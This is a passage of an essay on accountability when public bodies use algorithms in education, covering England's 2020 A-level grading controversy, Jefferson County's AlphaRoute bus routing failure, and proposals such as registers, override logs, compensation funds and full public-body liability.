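English universities offer most places on condition that applicants get certain grades in their A-levels, the exams at the end of school. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled the exams. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to have grades calculated instead and to develop an appeal process, according to the House of Commons record of a later hearing.

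Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. In larger classes, Ofqual's model used the teachers' ranking but not their grades. It predicted how many pupils at the school would get each grade, based on the school's past results and this year's pupils' earlier exam results, and then assigned the grades in rank order. Suppose teachers give four history pupils in a class of 20 an A, but the model predicts only two As. The pupils ranked third and fourth get a B, however good their work was. In a class of five, all four would keep their As, because the model used teachers' grades for very small groups.

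When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of A-level grades had been lowered, according to City AM's *Ofqual boss Sally Collier quits after exams fiasco*, and many applicants lost their university places.

Outsiders had little chance to find problems in advance. A committee of MPs asked Ofqual to publish the details of its model immediately. Ofqual refused because schools could have used them to work out their pupils' grades early, as HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020) explains. That was a fair reason not to publish, but it didn't rule out a confidential check. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts, who declined to take part because they thought Ofqual's confidentiality agreement would stop them from commenting on the model afterwards.

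Pupils could appeal only through their school, which could argue that the exam board had used the wrong data or made a procedural mistake or, in narrow circumstances, that the school's past results were a poor guide. The school could not appeal on the grounds that, say, its third-ranked history pupil deserved an A. Just before the results, ministers promised that pupils could also rely on their marks in mock exams. Ofqual published the criteria for this on 15 August and then withdrew them.

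On 17 August the government dropped the model and gave pupils their teachers' grades, or the calculated grade if it was higher. University places were harder to correct, and some applicants who now had the grades they needed had to wait a year because their course was full.

Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned on 25 August, days before she was due to answer MPs' questions, according to ITV News' *Ofqual chief regulator Sally Collier quits role after A-levels exam results fiasco* (2020). The next day the education department announced that its most senior official, Jonathan Slater, would leave. The London Economic reported that Williamson apologised but resisted calls to resign. He stayed in office until September 2021.

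The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", according to Strathspey Herald's *From ‘mutant algorithms’ to resignations*. This is a clear case of Nissenbaum's complaint about blaming the computer. The model kept grades close to those of earlier years, as officials had designed it to do.

Collier ran the body that built the model, so she was not a crumple zone in Elish's sense. But Ofqual's chair told MPs that the regulator had first advised holding exams with pupils spaced apart. Ministers made the decision to cancel the exams and calculate grades, while the two people who left were both officials.

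How much blame Williamson deserves depends partly on what he knew. Jon Coles, who runs a large group of schools, wrote to him about the grading on 10 July 2020, in a letter that the public inquiry into the pandemic has since released (Coles, 2025, *Letter from Jon Coles (United Learning)*). In October 2025 Coles told the inquiry that he had warned Williamson of "serious unfairness", and that Williamson had replied that Coles might be right but it was too late to act. Williamson told the inquiry that he didn't recall saying this, Tes reported. The inquiry obtained sworn evidence from both men, which Jefferson County's parents did not get from anyone, but it did so five years after the grades.

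A private organisation may not have to answer to a public forum. The International Baccalaureate Organization, a foundation that runs its own school-leaving exams, also used an algorithm to grade about 170,000 students in 2020. According to Wang, it didn't disclose exactly how the algorithm worked, and at first offered unhappy students only its normal paid appeals or a paid retake. England's pupils could at least put pressure on ministers, who had to face voters and parliament.

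### Named officials, contracts and trade secrets

Jefferson County's experience shows that naming an official to answer for each system, as is commonly proposed, isn't enough. Under its standard contract, the board appoints an administrator, and the chief financial officer does the job if the board appoints no one. The contracts that Prismatic Services examined named nobody, so the duty fell to the chief financial officer, who had no particular knowledge of buses. The data privacy agreement did name a representative, the head of the district's mapping department. He was one of the few people planning the routes, but the transport department was still left out.

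A named official therefore needs the power to stop a launch, access to the people who will run the system, and a duty to report bad news to the board. Without these, naming someone only determines in advance who will be blamed. In its formal response, the district accepted 16 of the auditor's 17 recommendations. The exception was a recommendation to put a manager in charge of each contract, which the district believed it already did, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024).

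Better contract terms would probably have done more, such as requiring final routes by 1 June and making the last payment depend on a test. If the district had sent drivers out on the routes of 28 of the 567 buses in AlphaRoute's plan, about 5%, with a realistic wait at each stop, it would almost certainly have found that buses were running late. Instead, AlphaRoute billed for the last payment on 20 July, three days after it delivered the final routes.

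The district's standard contract also lets it audit the contractor, but staff didn't use that contract for the 2022 agreement. An audit clause also has to specify who may see the results. AlphaRoute complained that the auditor had revealed proprietary information by printing screenshots of its software, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024). A contract could settle this beforehand by letting the auditor see everything and publish whatever the public needs to judge the result.

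Limits on trade secrecy matter most when people can't check a result without the code or data, as with Houston's teacher scores or the formula that Nevada's vendor keeps secret. Secrecy was a smaller problem in Jefferson County, where the district lacked simple facts, such as how many pupils would have longer rides and how long each driver's day would be. AlphaRoute could have supplied these without revealing how its optimiser worked, and the district could have refused to go ahead without them.

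### Registers, impact assessments and override logs

A public register lists the algorithms that authorities use, so that families, journalists and auditors know what to ask about. The UK government has required central departments to publish such records since 2024, but the rule doesn't cover schools or local councils. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee said in *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025) that only 33 records had appeared by that January. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only about 5% of the AI systems that central government bodies reported to it were in the Dutch public register.

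These counts show poor compliance, but even full compliance might not change much. A register entry for Jefferson County's buses would have told parents that the district used an optimiser to reduce the number of drivers it needed. The entry would have helped them only if it also gave the boarding times, or the number of pupils whose ride would exceed an hour. A register would have been more useful in Gothenburg, where families didn't know that software had assigned their children to schools.

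In an impact assessment, an authority works out who could be harmed before it goes ahead. The Dutch auditors found that government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems. Even a completed assessment can fail to affect the decision if the people who want a plan can repeat the assessment until the plan passes. Jefferson County has a procedure for checking whether its plans are racially fair. Members of a community committee told Louisville Public Media that the proposal to cut magnet school buses failed this check in November 2023 and again in February 2024. In March a group of senior district staff passed the proposal, and in April the board approved the cuts.

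Internal auditors should also be able to report to the board without going through the managers whose work they are examining. Kentucky's state auditor examined Jefferson County Public Schools on the legislature's orders and reported in June 2026 that the former superintendent had controlled the internal audit process, including by reviewing and filtering information, and that staff feared retaliation (Kentucky Auditor, *Auditor Ball Releases JCPS Special Examination Outlining a Roadmap for the Future*, 2026).

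If the software had made staff log a reason and the extra minutes for each of the 5,000 stops added in Louisville, anyone could have settled the main factual question by counting how many corrected AlphaRoute's omissions. This override log would also have shown within days that the buses no longer had time for their later runs. But busy staff may choose the first reason on the menu, or avoid written records. One district leader told the auditor they felt encouraged to text instead of email, because people thought the public was less likely to be able to obtain text messages.

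### Paying for the harm

A compensation fund can pay people before anyone has established who was to blame. The Dutch government did something similar when it cancelled fines and repayments for students whom DUO had selected unlawfully. In the invented funding error, a ministry could set aside 0.5% of its €200 million budget, or €1 million, as a fund and restore the district's €300,000 within weeks. It could then try to recover the money from the vendor.

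A compensation fund can help a school that lost money, provided the payment arrives in time to keep the teachers, but money is a poor remedy for a child who has spent a year at the wrong school. The fund also takes money from every school to pay for the mistakes of a few officials. If those officials never have to explain what happened, a reliable fund could make them less careful. The ministry should therefore have to publish each payment with the fault that led to it.

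### Full responsibility for the public body

The simplest rule would be that the public body answers to families for everything, including the vendor's mistakes. Families have no contract with the vendor, while the public body chose it, decided what the software should aim for, and has the legal power to change the result. Families would always know whom to ask, and the arguments in the table of excuses could continue without delaying the repair. A body that has to pay for failures also has a reason to test software before using it. The rule resembles the Italian courts' position that an automated decision always belongs to the authority with the power to make it.

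The main objection is that a district can't inspect what it has bought. In *A learning curve?*, a review for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Nuffield Foundation, Samson and Pothong (2025) found that UK schools lack independent expert guidance on educational technology and rely too much on marketing. Existing support for buyers covers administrative software, which would include most allocation systems, but not teaching tools. A district with three schools is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge a risk model, and a large vendor has little reason to change its contract for such a small customer.

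Making the district pay can also hurt the wrong people. If it owes €300,000 in compensation, the money comes out of the budget that also pays its teachers. The district may not be able to recover the money from the vendor either, because a small company may be unable to pay for a large failure unless the contract requires it to carry insurance.

This is a good argument for helping districts, but it doesn't excuse Jefferson County. The district spent $1.6 billion in 2023 and could have phoned Cincinnati, driven some of the routes, or listened to its own transport department. None of this required access to AlphaRoute's code. It had too few drivers to keep the old routes, but it could have introduced the changes at a few schools first, as it had once planned.

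Some faults are harder to find. Checking whether a dropout score is accurate, for example, requires following pupils for years and comparing many districts. Samson and Pothong see a case for an expert body to evaluate and audit AI tools for schools. Such a body could test a product once on behalf of all districts, so a small district would need to check only its own data and results.

Whoever chose the software should have to explain and repair the harm it causes. A district that picks its own vendor should answer in full to the families affected, and settle with the vendor afterwards. If a state or ministry imposes the software, that body should answer to the families instead. Nevada's districts did not choose the score that determines their at-risk funding, so if the score turns out to be wrong, the state should explain the error and make up the lost funding.
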